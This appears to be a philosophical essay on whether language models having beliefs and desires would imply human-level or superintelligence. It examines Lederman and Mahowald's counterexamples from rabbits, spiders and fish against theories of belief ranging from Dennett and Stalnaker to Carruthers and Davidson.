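# Beliefs without high intelligence: simple animals, language models and the superintelligence question

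## The argument from rabbits, spiders and fish

A propositional attitude, or attitude for short, is a mental state directed at how things are or might be. The standard examples are belief, which is taking something to be the case, and desire, which is wanting some outcome. An intention, a settled aim to do something, is another. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants Australia to win the Ashes, a cricket series, and so has the attitude of desire toward the proposition that Australia wins the Ashes. Beliefs and desires guide action together. For example, a person who wants coffee and believes that the shop on the corner sells it walks to the corner. People often explain one another's behavior in these terms, and they explain the behavior of dogs and cats in much the same way.

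In recent years philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to act as an assistant or agent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat the question as equivalent to asking whether such a system has a mind. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald (2024) argued that a positive answer, though it can sound alarming, would not imply that the system is close to matching or outdoing people. They pointed out that many philosophical accounts attribute such attitudes to rabbits, spiders and fish, and that hardly anyone worries about how intelligent those animals might become.

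### Three thresholds

"High intelligence" can mean at least three things in this debate. General intelligence is the ability to solve new problems across many domains. "Human-level" describes how well a system does compared with people, rather than how broad its abilities are. Superintelligence is ability far above that of the best humans in nearly all domains.

Breadth and degree of ability can vary separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates generality and performance separately. The performance levels run from that of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to a level above all humans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, ranks near the top for performance but counts as narrow. The chatbots of 2024 were rated as broad but inconsistent,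 and no better overall than an unskilled person. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues had sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead.

Writers often use "general" and "human-level" interchangeably. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) warns against this with a story in which a company announces an artificial intelligence. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and its makers explain that the system is human-level and that most people cannot do those things either.

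Some definitions of superintelligence set a very high bar. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the gap, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

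### Intelligence and having a mind

All three thresholds presuppose some idea of what intelligence is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which applies to both animals and machines. Legg and Hutter reached this definition by comparing dozens of existing ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists three features those definitions share: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with its surroundings, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change.

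They also gave the definition a mathematical form. An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with a ceiling of 1. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

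Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. No computer can calculate K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that the formula is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. This report uses the formula conceptually, to treat intelligence as a matter of degree on one scale from the simplest reactive agents to the best possible one.

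Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is far from having a mind, as one of their own examples shows. Someone tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many will land heads and is paid for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, so a device that can do nothing else plays as well as possible. If the coins are biased, the device may do worse than a player that keeps count and adjusts. We can score both players without deciding whether either believes anything about the coins. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent running on an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded widely enough, and that understanding or consciousness matters to the score only where it affects performance. Having a goal doesn't imply having a desire either, because a goal in their framework is just a reward signal that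 the environment supplies.

Intelligence in this sense depends on how well an agent succeeds, and over how wide a range. An agent has a mind, in the sense of having attitudes, if beliefs, desires and intentions lie behind what it does. The giant table might score very high without believing anything, while a rabbit might score low even though it believes that a fox is near and wants to get away. But an animal whose beliefs and desires regularly steer it to food and away from foxes must succeed at something, so attitudes plausibly bring a little intelligence with them, and the dispute is about how much.

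### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, Lederman and Mahowald's reasoning comes to this:

1. Some simple animals, such as rabbits, spiders and fish, have beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Those animals are not highly intelligent.
3. So having attitudes does not suffice for high intelligence.
4. So attributing attitudes to a language model does not by itself attribute high intelligence to it.

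The argument uses rabbits, spiders and fish as counterexamples to the claim that everything that has attitudes is highly intelligent. A single species with attitudes but without high intelligence is enough to refute that claim, so the argument could succeed with rabbits alone even if spiders turned out to have no beliefs.

The conclusion is only that having attitudes does not imply high intelligence. A given model could still have attitudes and be highly intelligent, and Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether models are intelligent. Attitudes could also be *evidence* of high intelligence. Suppose that everything highly intelligent has attitudes, and write H for "highly intelligent" and A for "has attitudes". Then P(H given A) = P(H) / P(A), which is larger than P(H) if P(H) is above zero and P(A) is below one. Learning that a system has attitudes rules out its being like a stone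 or a falling apple, which makes high intelligence somewhat more likely, though perhaps by very little. The argument does not address the size of this effect.

How much the animals add to the argument depends on how much intelligence attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions are supposed to require. Ordinary people are enough to show that attitudes don't require superintelligence, since they have attitudes and aren't superintelligent. But they can't show that attitudes don't require *human-level* or general intelligence, because they set the standard for the first and are the usual model of the second. For those stronger conclusions, the argument needs examples of believers less intelligent than humans.

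| Claim under attack | Is an ordinary adult a counterexample? | Is a rabbit, spider or fish a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes imply superintelligence | Yes | Yes, if it has attitudes |
| Attitudes imply human-level intelligence | No | Yes, if it has attitudes |
| Attitudes imply general intelligence | No | Only if it has attitudes and its abilities are narrow |

The last row is the hardest to establish. Few people would dispute that a rabbit falls below the human median on most cognitive tasks. But this doesn't show that its abilities are narrow, because an animal could handle many kinds of problem without being good at any of them by human standards.

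Lederman and Mahowald conclude that attitudes in language models do not imply that human or superhuman intelligence is "just around the corner". This conclusion concerns the near future, while the four steps concern what a system is like now. The steps do show that we can't infer that such intelligence is near merely from the fact that models have attitudes. But they give no reason to think the forecast is false, since it could rest on how fast the models are improving, which the comparison with rabbits doesn't address.

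### From assertion to conditional

The wording of the passage changed during 2024, which affects what the argument can establish. In the January and February drafts, Lederman and Mahowald asserted that rabbits, spiders and "possibly even fish" have beliefs, desires and intentions. They added that these animals "are not super-intelligent", and named as opponents Bubeck and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* reported early experiments with the language model GPT-4.

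In the journal version, published that September, Lederman and Mahowald wrote only that "on a wide array of philosophical views" the animals have attitudes. One of those views is interpretationism, which holds that a system has attitudes if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. The passage now ends with the remark that "few fear superintelligent sardines".

The published claim is in effect a conditional: if one of these views is right, then attitudes do not bring high intelligence with them. Lederman and Mahowald therefore no longer have to settle what goes on in a spider. A flat assertion about spiders fit poorly with their admission, in the same paper, that no theory of attitudes is universally accepted. They could also drop the hesitation over fish, because it is easier to say what a theory implies about fish than what is true of them. The conditional is also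 well suited to readers who accept their case for attitudes in language models. That case is interpretationist and depends on how well attitudes explain the models' behaviour. Such readers have to apply the same standard to rabbits, and if rabbits meet it, those readers cannot treat attitudes as a mark of high intelligence.

However, the argument gives people with stricter theories of belief no reason to accept its conclusion. If belief required the ability to reason in language, rabbits, spiders and fish would have no beliefs, all the known believers would be human, and we might learn a good deal about a model's intelligence by showing that it had beliefs in this strict sense. The drafts ruled out such a theory by asserting that the animals do have attitudes, but the published version does not rule it out. The number of liberal theories is also weak support by itself, since many different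 views can share a mistake.

The remark about sardines also weakens the other premise. Taken literally, "few fear superintelligent sardines" is about what people fear, whereas "These animals are not super-intelligent" is about the animals themselves. Nobody is likely to dispute either claim, and the joke is a good one, but it relies on fish, the group about which the drafts were hesitant. All the versions share a more serious gap. The conclusion mentions human as well as superhuman intelligence, but the supporting remark concerns only superintelligence, which ordinary people also lack. The argument needs the equally safe premise that the animals are below the human level.

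The published text no longer presents Bubeck and colleagues as opponents and cites them only for GPT-4's ability to draw and manipulate pictures through code. The change was sensible. As their title indicates, they took their experiments to show the first signs of *general* intelligence, a claim about breadth that falls well short of superintelligence. They also argued from what GPT-4 could do when they tested it, without using the premise that attitudes imply intelligence, so a counterexample to that premise doesn't affect their argument.

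### Three ways to resist

An opponent can deny that the animals have attitudes. Perhaps a spider runs on fixed routines that merely look like the pursuit of a goal. The opponent must then say what belief requires that the spider lacks, and whether language models have it. If the models lack it too, they have no attitudes either, and the alarming inference lacks its starting premise. The reply helps the opponent only if models meet the requirements for belief and spiders do not.

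Another option is to argue that the animals are intelligent. They clearly lack human-level intelligence, but they may have general intelligence, which is hard to rule out partly because animals are so hard to test. Legg and Hutter list several difficulties. People design the tests around their own senses, whereas rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell. An experimenter cannot tell an animal what the task is and has to guide it with rewards, so a poor result may mean only that the animal never worked out what the experimenter wanted. It is also unclear how to validate such a test. Legg and Hutter point out that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

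Finally, an opponent can accept everything about the animals but deny that the lesson applies to language models, because the evidence is of a different kind. Observers credit a rabbit with beliefs because of how it forages and flees. Lederman and Mahowald base their case for attitudes in language models on the models' partial success at intellectual tasks, such as solving mathematical word problems, keeping track of the things a text mentions, and reasoning about social situations. The behaviour that supports attributing beliefs to a model may therefore also be evidence of its intelligence, in a way that a rabbit's fleeing is not. Strictly, this does not refute the conclusion, which concerns only what the attribution implies by itself. But people always attribute beliefs to a model on the basis of its behaviour, and anyone who wants to know how intelligent the model is will look at that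 behaviour directly.

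## What theories of belief demand of a believer

The published version of the argument relies on theories on which rabbits, spiders and fish have attitudes, but theories of belief differ in what they require. Some require only a certain pattern in behaviour, while others require command of a language. The more a theory requires, the more ability a believer must have, and the less useful the animals are as counterexamples.

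### Explaining behaviour well

Interpretationists hold that a system has attitudes, such as beliefs, as long as they explain its behaviour well, whatever its nerves or circuits are like and whether or not it is conscious. The best-known interpretationists are the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, although Davidson added requirements that exclude animals. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a similar view for machines in 1979.

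Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, power and tractability taken together. An explanation is accurate if its predictions come true often enough. It is powerful if it yields predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify without first looking at what the system did. It is tractable if the predictions are easy to work out. How well an explanation has to do may also depend on how good the competing explanations are.

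Suppose someone explains an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground. The explanation is tractable, since anyone can work out where a thing with that desire will go. But it has hardly any power, because we can't tell when the apple "wants" to fall until it falls. If we specified in advance when it has the desire, our predictions would often be false. An explanation based on gravity is harder to apply but far more accurate and powerful.

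When a person buys a cup of coffee, by contrast, we explain the purchase by her desire for coffee and her belief that buying a cup is the best way to get some. This explanation also lets us predict that she won't want more after drinking a lot of it, and that she may want coffee again tomorrow. Atomic physics could in principle predict her movements more exactly, but nobody could do the calculation. Explaining her behavior by belief and desire is somewhat less accurate and powerful, but far more tractable. Interpretationists therefore conclude that people, unlike apples, have attitudes.

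They also hold that people can be wrong about which explanations are good. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that worked from stock phrases, fools someone for an hour. That person would be mistaken to credit ELIZA with beliefs, because treating it as a table of ready-made replies predicts its blunders much better. But an explanation can fail in places and still be good overall. Biology explains shivering and slips of the tongue better than beliefs do, though what people believe and want still explains most of what they do.

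A rabbit easily passes the tests. If it wants to avoid foxes and believes that one is behind the hedge, it should freeze or run to its burrow, stay away from the hedge for a while, and come out again when it is hungry enough. We can specify the fox, the burrow and the hunger independently, and nobody could make the same predictions from the chemistry of the rabbit's brain. The same is largely true of a fish that feeds, hides and avoids a place where something attacked it.

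With a spider, there is more risk that a simple mechanism will explain the behaviour better than beliefs and desires do. *On being Simple Minded*, by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, describes caterpillars that find food by climbing trees toward the light. When one eye receives more light than the other, the legs on that side move more slowly, and the animal turns toward the light. If experimenters put lights at the bottom of the trees, the caterpillars climb down and starve, and a caterpillar blinded in one eye walks in circles. The mechanism predicts all of this. It is as easy to apply as the explanation that the caterpillars want leaves and believe that the leaves are at the top, and it is much more accurate, so an interpretationist should deny that they have any such beliefs. A spider has attitudes only if no comparable mechanism accounts for what it does. Jumping spiders take roundabout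 routes to their prey, which suggests that no such mechanism explains their behaviour, but a spider that sits in a web might be more like the caterpillar.

The power test requires a little ability, because if a system acted sensibly in only one situation, there would be nothing further to predict with the hypothesis. But the "wide range of circumstances" could all concern food, shelter and enemies, whereas general intelligence requires success across many domains.

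### The rationality condition

Lederman and Mahowald's February 2024 draft gave a stricter definition, on which a system has attitudes, roughly, if and only if the hypothesis that it has them *and is rational* explains its behaviour well. The published definition leaves out rationality, which moves it further from tradition. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett and Davidson both hold that a believer's behaviour must be interpretable as rational in light of its beliefs and desires. The omission could matter, because rationality sounds like a form of intelligence. If it is, the draft's definition makes belief require some intelligence, and the argument tries to keep the two separate.

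The published definition still requires some rationality, although it no longer mentions it. Beliefs and desires predict behaviour only if the system tends to do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. If the woman in the coffee example were as likely to walk away from the shop as into it, the hypothesis that she wants coffee would fail the test of accuracy.

Any rationality condition on belief has to be weak, because people wouldn't meet a strict one. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers points out that nobody has time to check that each new belief is consistent with all their existing beliefs before adopting it. Comparing the new belief with each old one isn't enough, because three claims can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. The check would have to cover combinations of beliefs, and a hundred beliefs form about 10^30 of them. A condition that ordinary people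 can satisfy can require only that what a system does usually fits what it believes and wants.

Rationality in this weak sense, over a small range of aims, amounts to some intelligence. Acting sensibly on one's beliefs brings success in the situations where those aims matter, and Legg and Hutter's measure counts success. But the measure covers all environments, and an animal that is rational only about food and foxes may do badly in nearly all the others. Rationality also concerns only the fit between attitudes and action, so a rabbit that acts sensibly on its few simple beliefs is as rational in this sense as a chess grandmaster. The rabbit is far less able because it can form fewer beliefs and cannot work out their consequences nearly as far ahead.

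Only a much broader condition would cause trouble for the argument, such as requiring a believer to be able to pursue almost any aim sensibly, including aims quite new to it. Belief would then come close to requiring general intelligence. Neither the draft nor the published paper includes such a condition.

### Patterns of dispositions

Dispositionalists identify beliefs and desires with tendencies, which can exist without ever showing themselves, as a glass can be fragile without breaking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which an animal desires an outcome when it tends to do things that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. It believes something when it tends to do things that would get it what it wants if that belief and all its others were true.

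Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so we cannot assign them one at a time. A rabbit that sits still in the open might want to live and believe that no fox is near, or it might want to be eaten and believe that a fox is near. Only its behaviour over many situations rules out the second reading. Accounts like Stalnaker's are therefore very close to interpretationism, and they make it just as easy to count as a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that even a simple program that learns from rewards could count as having beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Rabbits, spiders and fish all qualify, and they need very little intelligence to do so.

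The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a more demanding version, which adds conscious experience. On his view, belief involves tendencies to act, to think further thoughts and to have certain experiences. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will go there when she wants milk, conclude that she needn't buy any, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. A creature with only part of this pattern is a borderline believer. A rabbit that flees and also feels alarm has a fair amount of it. A spider may have only the behaviour, and how much a fish has depends largely on whether it feels anything.

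Borderline cases are awkward for Lederman and Mahowald's argument, which treats having attitudes as a yes-or-no matter. A borderline believer is only a borderline counterexample to the claim that all believers are highly intelligent. Belief is also connected to ability on this view, since an animal that draws more conclusions from what it believes comes closer to the full pattern. But the experiential part of the pattern requires no ability. On the hedonic theory of desire, for instance, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case. A very stupid animal could meet that condition.

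### The thermostat objection

Accounts based on behaviour face the well-known objection that they may count even a thermostat as a believer. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 70 degrees Fahrenheit. We could say that it wants the room to be at 70 degrees and believes that the room is colder. This description is easy to apply and nearly always predicts what the thermostat will do. Critics object that if this is enough for belief, these accounts no longer describe what anyone means by the word. Carruthers makes this complaint against Dennett, and adds that by this standard it is almost trivial that virtually all creatures have beliefs.

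Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher William Child between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has certain beliefs as long as we can interpret it as having them. The supplemented version adds a further condition. For Dennett, the condition is that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat fails this condition, because "the metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch" is as easy to use as talk of wants and beliefs, and also lets us predict what will happen if the switch rusts. The published tests have a similar effect, because they let the standard for a good explanation depend on which other explanations are available. McCarthy was more permissive. Lederman and Mahowald report that he thought it straightforward to ascribe mental states to thermostats,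 though less useful than for machines whose workings are hidden from us.

The supplement separates rabbits from thermostats, but it also makes belief depend partly on how simple the alternative explanation is. Suppose biologists found a short list of rules that predicted everything a spider does. The spider would then turn out to have no beliefs, although nothing about it had changed. An interpretationist can reply that it never had any, because the better explanation existed before anyone found it, just as ELIZA had none even while it was fooling someone. This reply seems right, but it means that anyone who attributes beliefs to spiders on these grounds is predicting that biologists won't find such rules.

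Another option is to distinguish two senses of having an attitude. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* allows that a thermostat may have no attitudes in the ordinary sense but counts it as having "generalized" ones, such as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and having 70 degrees as its goal. Most people who say a rabbit is afraid of a fox mean more than that it has an attitude in this generalized sense.

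The objection weakens interpretationism more than it weakens Lederman and Mahowald's argument. If thermostats had beliefs, they would be better counterexamples than rabbits, since nobody thinks a thermostat is intelligent, but the conclusion would be less interesting. People who are alarmed that a language model might have beliefs and desires have a different sense in mind from the one that applies to thermostats. Animals such as rabbits are useful examples because many people accept that they have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

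### Representations inside the believer

Representationalists avoid the problem by requiring a particular kind of internal state. To believe that a fox is near, an animal must contain something that represents a fox as being near, and this representation must play the right part in producing the animal's behavior. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Schwitzgebel judged in 2011 that probably most philosophers of mind held some view of this kind, so it matters a good deal whether simple animals meet these conditions.

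The philosopher Jerry Fodor set three conditions for internal states to count as beliefs and desires. The states must be able to be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And the familiar generalisations about belief and desire, such as that a creature tends to do what it believes will get it what it wants, must be largely true of them. None of these conditions requires a creature to have many beliefs, or beliefs about many subjects.

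Fred Dretske's account adds an explanation of how a state comes to represent one thing rather than another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, for Dretske, a state carries the information that p if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1 whenever the state occurs. But a state that always carried true information could never be a false belief. Dretske therefore holds that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it. Suppose that a young rabbit comes to have a certain brain state only when a fox is near. The state then represents a fox, and if a rag soaked in fox scent later triggers it, the rabbit has misrepresented its surroundings. A thermometer also carries information, but it never learned anything, so on this account it doesn't represent anything in the way a believer does. Dretske's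 account does require some intelligence, since the animal has to be able to learn, but it need not learn much.

Rabbits probably qualify as believers. Experiments indicate that rats can act on learned representations of outcomes, and rabbits are unlikely to be very different. We need experiments to judge whether spiders and fish qualify, because two animals can behave alike in everyday life even if only one of them represents what it is seeking.

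Some theories go further and require an internal organisation like ours. Psychofunctionalists define belief and desire by their roles in a scientific theory of the human mind. A rabbit might qualify, but a fish or a spider might be too different. Critics call this chauvinistic because the requirement is similarity to humans rather than ability, so it could also exclude an alien that argued and planned as well as we do.

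### Carruthers on bees and spiders

Carruthers argues that insects have beliefs even by representationalist standards, and he rejects the view that being interpretable as having beliefs is enough. On his account, beliefs and desires must be distinct states with their own causal roles, with beliefs guiding action and desires motivating it. They must also have parts, and how they combine to produce action must depend on those parts. If I believe that it will rain here today, I won't go out to water my plants. But if one part of the belief is different, so that I expect rain *there* today or here *next week*, I may well water them.

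Much insect behaviour falls short of this. The Australian digger wasp builds a tower topped with a bell over the burrow where she lays her eggs, to keep out a smaller parasitic wasp. Perception guides each stage, and a simple rule determines when it ends. If someone buries the tower while she is building it, she carries on until it is tall enough. But if someone buries it after she has started on the bell, she doesn't notice, and she finishes a useless bell that lies half on the ground. When someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole. Carruthers thinks a fixed series of routines can explain all this, without any beliefs about what the structure is for.

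Honeybees do better when they navigate. A bee keeps track of its position by combining the directions and distances it has flown, and it can recognise landmarks. Back at the hive, it dances in a figure of eight on a vertical surface in the dark. The angle of the central run from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Other bees sample what the dancer is carrying and take the distance into account before deciding whether to go.

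The same information serves different purposes. Suppose that nectar lies 200 metres from the hive, at 30 degrees west of the sun. A bee at the hive that wants nectar flies 200 metres in that direction. A bee at the nectar that wants to go home has to turn the direction round, and flies 200 metres at 210 degrees. Carruthers gives a rule for these cases, which we can write as follows:

Believe(I am at G, and F is m metres from G at n degrees from the sun) + Desire(F) → Fly(m metres at n degrees)

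If the bee is at F and wants to reach G, it first swaps the two places and adds 180 degrees to the bearing. Its flight depends on where it is, where it wants to go, and how the stored information relates the two places. Carruthers requires this kind of sensitivity to parts.

Carruthers cites observations by the biologist Thomas Seeley in which bees seem to have remembered where nectar had been and matched a new dance to that memory. A feeding site had run out near the end of the day. The next morning, a few of the bees that had used it checked it from time to time. The others waited in the hive, watching the dances, and flew out again only when a dance indicated nectar at their old site. This is Carruthers's reply to a sceptic who might say that the taste of nectar simply switches on a routine for flying wherever the dance points. Any dance could trigger such a routine, so it doesn't predict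 that the bees would ignore dances for other places.

Another sceptical proposal is that the bee has a separate system for each task, such as scouting, returning to the hive and deciding whether to dance. Carruthers objects that the bee would need at least five such systems, each repeating the same demanding calculations of distance and direction, and that this duplication is unlikely because brain tissue uses so much energy. A sceptic could avoid the duplication by letting all the systems share one store of directions. But that would concede most of Carruthers's view, because a common store of information that serves whatever goal is currently active is close to what he means by belief and desire.

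Carruthers notes that jumping spiders choose a route from a perch and then follow it with the prey out of sight. He takes this to show simple planning as well as belief and desire. He offers no comparable case for fish.

The intelligence involved is small by human standards. Carruthers estimates that a mind could get by with a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. The bees' flexibility is also mostly limited to navigation and related decisions. If Carruthers is right, even a fairly strict representationalist can accept that an animal can have attitudes even if its abilities are narrow, which is the hardest premise Lederman and Mahowald might need.

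### Davidson's argument from language

Davidson reached the opposite conclusion. He argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has thoughts at all. He returned to the question in "Rational Animals" (1982) with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat toward an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks at the foot of the oak. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson's argument against this has three stages.

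The first concerns the web of beliefs that surrounds any single belief. To believe something about an oak tree, the dog must be able to think of a thing as a tree. Davidson held that this takes many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. The dog could lack any one of these beliefs, but if it had none of them, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. Desires and intentions also depend on beliefs, so a creature can have any one of these attitudes only if it has many related ones.

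In the second stage, Davidson uses surprise to argue that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised in his sense, I must not only be startled but also realize that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He thought that any creature that can think must be capable of surprise, because to believe something it must understand that it could be mistaken.

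The last stage links the concept of belief to language. To understand that a belief can be false, one must grasp the difference between how things seem to someone and how they are. Davidson thought that we acquire this idea by communicating. Two speakers react to the same object and to each other's reactions, much as a surveyor fixes the position of a distant tower by sighting it from two points. A creature on its own has only one line of sight. In outline:

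1. A creature with any attitude has a large web of beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Only a creature that communicates in language has the concept of belief.
4. So only a creature that communicates in language has any attitudes.

The second step is the most doubtful. A rabbit that finds its burrow blocked and runs to another has corrected a mistake. It had to replace one belief with another, but it didn't have to think about either of them. The coin example shows what surprise is like for people who already have the concept of belief, but not whether a creature could have beliefs without ever being surprised in that way. As for the first step, a rabbit may have a smaller and different web of beliefs about trees than we do. Davidson admitted that he could not prove the third step, although he saw no other way to arrive at the idea of objective truth.

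Carruthers adds that most people have no trouble with the idea of thought without language, and that scientists routinely use it to explain what animals do. He also notes that a language requirement would deny thoughts to infants and to people who have lost their language through brain damage. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, agrees with Davidson that concepts depend on language but denies that all intentions involve concepts. Her example is the group hunting of chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast. A chimpanzee might anticipate its part in driving prey toward another member of the group, and so have an intention for the future, without having concepts of what it is going to do. She acknowledges that the example is open to dispute, because several chimpanzees might simply be chasing the same animal at once. But the general point doesn't depend on this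 example. If a state can guide action without being made up of concepts, the dependence of concepts on language does not by itself exclude animals.

If Davidson is right, rabbits, spiders and fish have no beliefs, and anything that does have beliefs can speak, understand others, recognise mistakes and hold many connected beliefs on a wide range of subjects. This looks like at least some degree of general intelligence.

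These conditions still fall far short of superintelligence, since ordinary speakers meet all of them. They don't even require a typical adult's ability. A talkative six-year-old can be surprised to find her pocket empty and can tell her brother that he is wrong, but she would do worse than most adults on most cognitive tasks. So Lederman and Mahowald could use young children as their example instead of rabbits and still show that attitudes don't imply human-level intelligence. But that example wouldn't support their stronger claim that attitudes don't imply general intelligence.

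### Saying what an animal believes

In "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979), the philosopher Stephen Stich raised an objection that doesn't depend on surprise or on the concept of belief. When a dog digs in the yard for a bone, we naturally say it believes that a bone is buried there. But the dog knows nothing about skeletons, and might treat a convincing plastic imitation as the same sort of thing. We would hesitate to say that a person that ignorant had beliefs about *bones*. Other words are no better, because all our words come with connections that the dog doesn't make. It seems that no sentence of ours states what the dog believes, and it is hard to see what a belief with no particular content would be. Stich concluded that the question in his title has no clear yes-or-no answer.

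The problem is worse for simpler animals. A trout that takes an angler's fly might believe that there is an insect on the water, or food, or only something small that moves, and we may never find the right words for it.

Davidson makes a similar argument, and Carruthers replies that a creature can have a thought that we cannot put into our own words. Einstein may have had thoughts that nobody else could think, and they were still thoughts. We can also say that an ape fishing for termites believes, *of* the termites in the mound, that they are there, without claiming to know how she thinks of them. Experimenters can then find out which things she treats as alike. The content of a belief also doesn't have to resemble a sentence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a mouse's map of its surroundings represents them as being a certain way, and that we might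 use a spatial layout to specify what the map represents.

These replies seem sufficient. Stich's problem shows that our descriptions of animal beliefs are rough, but a rough description may still predict where the dog will dig. Even if belief did require content that humans can state, this would tell us little about intelligence, because a superintelligent alien with concepts too difficult for us would fail the requirement too, just as the trout does.

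### Concepts that recombine

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, a condition on concepts that many philosophers find plausible. If a creature can think that a is F and that b is G, it must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Someone who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep. If a creature couldn't do this, we would have reason to doubt that its thoughts were made up of separate concepts.

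Bees may not pass this test. They represent where nectar and possible nest sites are in relation to the hive, but Carruthers doubts that any bee ever explicitly represents where one possible nest site is in relation to another. His first reply is that bees may be able to form such beliefs but have no use for them, just as people can think that mountains are harder to eat than rocks but have never bothered to. This is convincing only if the bee's brain could produce the missing thought in the right circumstances, and Carruthers concedes that bees may lack the means to work out some of these relations.

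Carruthers later gave a better reply, which weakens the constraint. In his revised version, each component of a thought must be able to combine with *some* of the creature's other concepts, but not necessarily all of them. That is enough to show that the thought has parts. He attributes the unlimited recombination found in people to a separate ability, supposition, which appears early in life, as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. He argues that this ability evolved in creatures that already had beliefs and plans, since only they could use it.

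Even the strict constraint requires less intelligence than it seems to. A creature must be able to combine its concepts freely, but it doesn't need many of them. It could satisfy the constraint with concepts of just two things and two properties, if it could think all four thoughts that pair a thing with a property. Free recombination produces great intelligence only in a creature that has many concepts and some skill in telling which combinations are worth pursuing.

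### The verdicts compared

The phrase "a wide array of philosophical views" is fair if it refers to theories that define belief by behaviour. Including representationalism is an overstatement until experiments show that the animals have the right internal states. Of these theories, only Davidson's clearly implies that anything with beliefs has broad abilities.

| Account | What a believer needs | Rabbit | Spider | Fish | Intelligence required |
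|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interpretationism | Behaviour that we can interpret in terms of attitudes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Supplemented interpretationism | Behaviour that attitudes explain better than a simple mechanism does | Yes | Probably, for jumping spiders | Probably | Sensible action over a modest range of situations |
| Stalnaker's dispositionalism | Tendencies to act that fit beliefs and desires together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
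| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, think and have experiences | Largely | Borderline at best | Borderline | More as the pattern becomes fuller |
| Fodor's and Dretske's representationalism | Internal states that represent things and guide action | Probably | Depends on experiments | Depends on experiments | Little; some learning for Dretske |
| Carruthers | Distinct beliefs and desires with parts that matter to action | Probably | Yes, for jumping spiders | Depends on experiments | Flexibility in at least one domain |
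| Stich's worry about content | Beliefs that we can state | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer | None as such; similarity to humans |
| Evans's strict constraint | Concepts that recombine freely | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Little if the concepts are few |
| Davidson | Language and the concept of belief | No | No | No | Considerable and broad, but far below superintelligence |

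## Experiments on whether simple animals act on beliefs and desires

Evolution has fitted rabbits, spiders and fish to their natural habitats, so they may act sensibly there without representing what their acts will achieve. In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a two-part test. Suppose a rat presses a lever that delivers food. If it presses because it believes that pressing brings food, it should press less once pressing no longer makes food more likely. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less once it has lost its appetite for that food. An act that passes both parts is goal-directed, and Heyes and Dickinson were willing to explain only such acts by a belief and a desire.

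### Outcome devaluation in rats

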